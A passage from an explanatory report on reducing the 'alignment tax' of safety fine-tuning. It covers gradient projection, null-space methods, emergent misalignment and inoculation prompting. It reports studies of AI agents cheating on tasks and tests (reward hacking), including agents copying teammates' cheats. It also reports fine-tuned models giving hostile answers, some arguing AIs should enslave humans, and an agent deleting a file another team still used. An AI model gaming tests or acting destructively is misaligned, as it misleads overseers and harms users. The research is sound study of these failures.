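4. Compute the gradient for the safety task and subtract its component along each of those directions.
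5. Update the weights with the remainder.
6. Recompute the reference gradients every few steps, because they change as the model does.

Suppose a model has only three weights. The safety gradient is (2, 1, 2), and the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Step 3 turns the reference gradients into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and step 4 reduces the safety gradient to (0, 0, 2). This is perpendicular to both reference gradients, so a small update along it changes neither reference error. The update also improves safety more slowly, because its benefit is proportional to the squared length of the safety gradient, which has fallen from 9 to 4.

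The table shows the models' results after fine-tuning on safe answers and then on preferences. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately confusing text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before → ordinary training | Qwen2.5-7B: with projection | Llama-3.1-8B: before → ordinary training | Llama-3.1-8B: with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 44.8% → 95.5% | 97.1% | 56.6% → 99.9% | 94.5% |
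| IFEval | 64.3% → 51.9% | 64.0% | 67.3% → 43.3% | 57.7% |
| SimpleQA | 3.3% → 0.5% | 3.0% | 1.9% → 0.3% | 3.3% |
| MMLU | 73.5% → 72.1% | 70.6% | 71.1% → 69.0% | 70.0% |
| GPQA | 34.2% → 31.0% | 31.3% | 22.9% → 26.9% | 28.0% |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6% → 66.9% | 72.4% | 46.3% → 34.5% | 43.7% |

Projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following, but Llama was still almost ten points below its original IFEval score, and Qwen did worse on MMLU with projection than without it. The paper's summary figure makes the advantage look more general than it is. Qwen's average relative improvement over ten benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 42.7%, but most of that difference comes from SimpleQA, where going from 0.5% to 3.0% counts as a sixfold increase.

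The choice of reference data matters a lot. When Qwen was trained on preferences alone, its SimpleQA score was 1.9% with only helpfulness protected, 3.2% with only truthfulness protected, and 3.4% with both. Computing the reference gradients only once, at the start, gave 1.5%, about the same as no projection. Projection made fine-tuning on safe answers take 61% longer, but mixing in general data took even longer.

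Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of each layer instead. They run 1,000 texts on common sense, mathematics and programming through the model and record the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. Next, they find the input directions that these texts barely use, and let the safety update respond only to those. The update Δ then satisfies

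(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK ≈ WK

so the layer gives nearly the same outputs on those texts as before. Protecting a reference gradient works only for small steps, whereas this holds however far the weights move. Ronchetti's unlearning method uses the same idea.

In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and scores on seven general benchmarks barely changed, apart from a small gain on olympiad problems. In Llama-3-8B, harmful responses fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%, and its scores on olympiad problems and a test of graduate-level knowledge each fell by 0.7 points.

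Niu and colleagues also found that when they used 2,000 general texts instead of 500 to protect the models' general ability, the models kept more of it but became less safe, because fewer unused directions remained for the safety update. None of the seven general benchmarks covers harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, so the results provide little evidence about the skill closest to refusing.

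### When projection has nothing left to use

If the failure and the skill share one direction, subtracting the skill's direction from the safety update leaves nothing. This is the 0° case in Young's geometry, and a better estimate of the direction doesn't help.

The same limit applies to methods that protect a layer's outputs. Suppose a valid correction produces the inputs (1, 0) at some layer, and pushback without evidence produces (0.995, 0.1). An update that must preserve the output on the valid correction can change only the weight on the second number. To change the output on the pushback by 1, it must change that weight by 10, whereas an unrestricted update needs a weight change of only about 1. The larger change will also affect the output on any other prompt where the second number isn't zero. If both exchanges produce exactly (1, 0), no change to this layer can make it produce different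 outputs for them.

As in unlearning, these methods protect only the abilities that the reference data covers. Adding examples of valid corrections to that data would protect the model's ability to accept them, but might slow or stop progress against yielding.

Projection relies on distinctions the model already makes. If the model's representations of two exchanges are alike at every layer, a developer has to train the model to tell them apart, much as SMART did for flattery.

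### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also spread a narrow failure to unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some of these answers, it argued that AIs should enslave humans.

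In a control experiment, they trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but had the user request it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so writing insecure code was not enough to cause the problem. The original model had apparently generalized from the malice or carelessness that its training examples implied.

Later work found evidence of shared machinery. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from one fine-tuned model. Removing this direction also reduced misaligned behavior in copies they had fine-tuned on different harmful data.

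Cheating can spread in a similar way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an August 2026 Anthropic study, which found that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. A developer who accidentally rewards cheating, for instance with a faulty automatic test, could therefore cause this misalignment as well as inflate test scores.

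### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting limits this spread by asking for the bad behavior during training. The developer adds an instruction such as "write insecure code" to the training examples and leaves it out when the model is in use. The method is similar to preventative steering, but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

Training pushes up the score of each next token in the training data in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives a token in the insecure code a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Training then puts less pressure on the model's general character to change, because the instruction already makes the insecure code likely.

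*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect can be selective. The researchers trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, still in capitals. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code.

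*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment that came from learning to cheat by 75–90%, even though they still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

A developer has to know which trait to name in the training instruction, and the model may still show that trait when a later prompt resembles the instruction. For flattery, the instruction might be "agree with whatever the user says". That also covers agreeing with valid corrections, so it would be worth testing whether a model trained this way still accepts them.

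### Cheating rates across models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models. In one of the 25 scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
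|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable public models, so a model can be very good at these tasks without cheating often. Ability alone doesn't determine the cheating rate, since the Gemini 4 models are also highly capable and cheated at least ten times as often as Astra. The smaller differences between models are less certain, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

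As with guess rates, comparing cheating rates across models can't show how making any one model cheat less affected its other abilities. The cheating rates also don't show whether cheating shares machinery with a useful skill, such as finding unusual solutions.

How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A single agent's low cheating rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how often agents cheat in a team.

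Instructions also change how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking challenges, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning. In four models, however, a warning increased it. The UK's AI Security Institute finds cheating with an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. Even an accurate rate doesn't measure severity. The institute warns that more capable models could do more harm at the same rate, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

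Cheating can also distort measurements of the alignment tax. When given no warning, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a developer trained such a model to stop cheating, its score could fall by up to 15 percentage points with no loss of skill.
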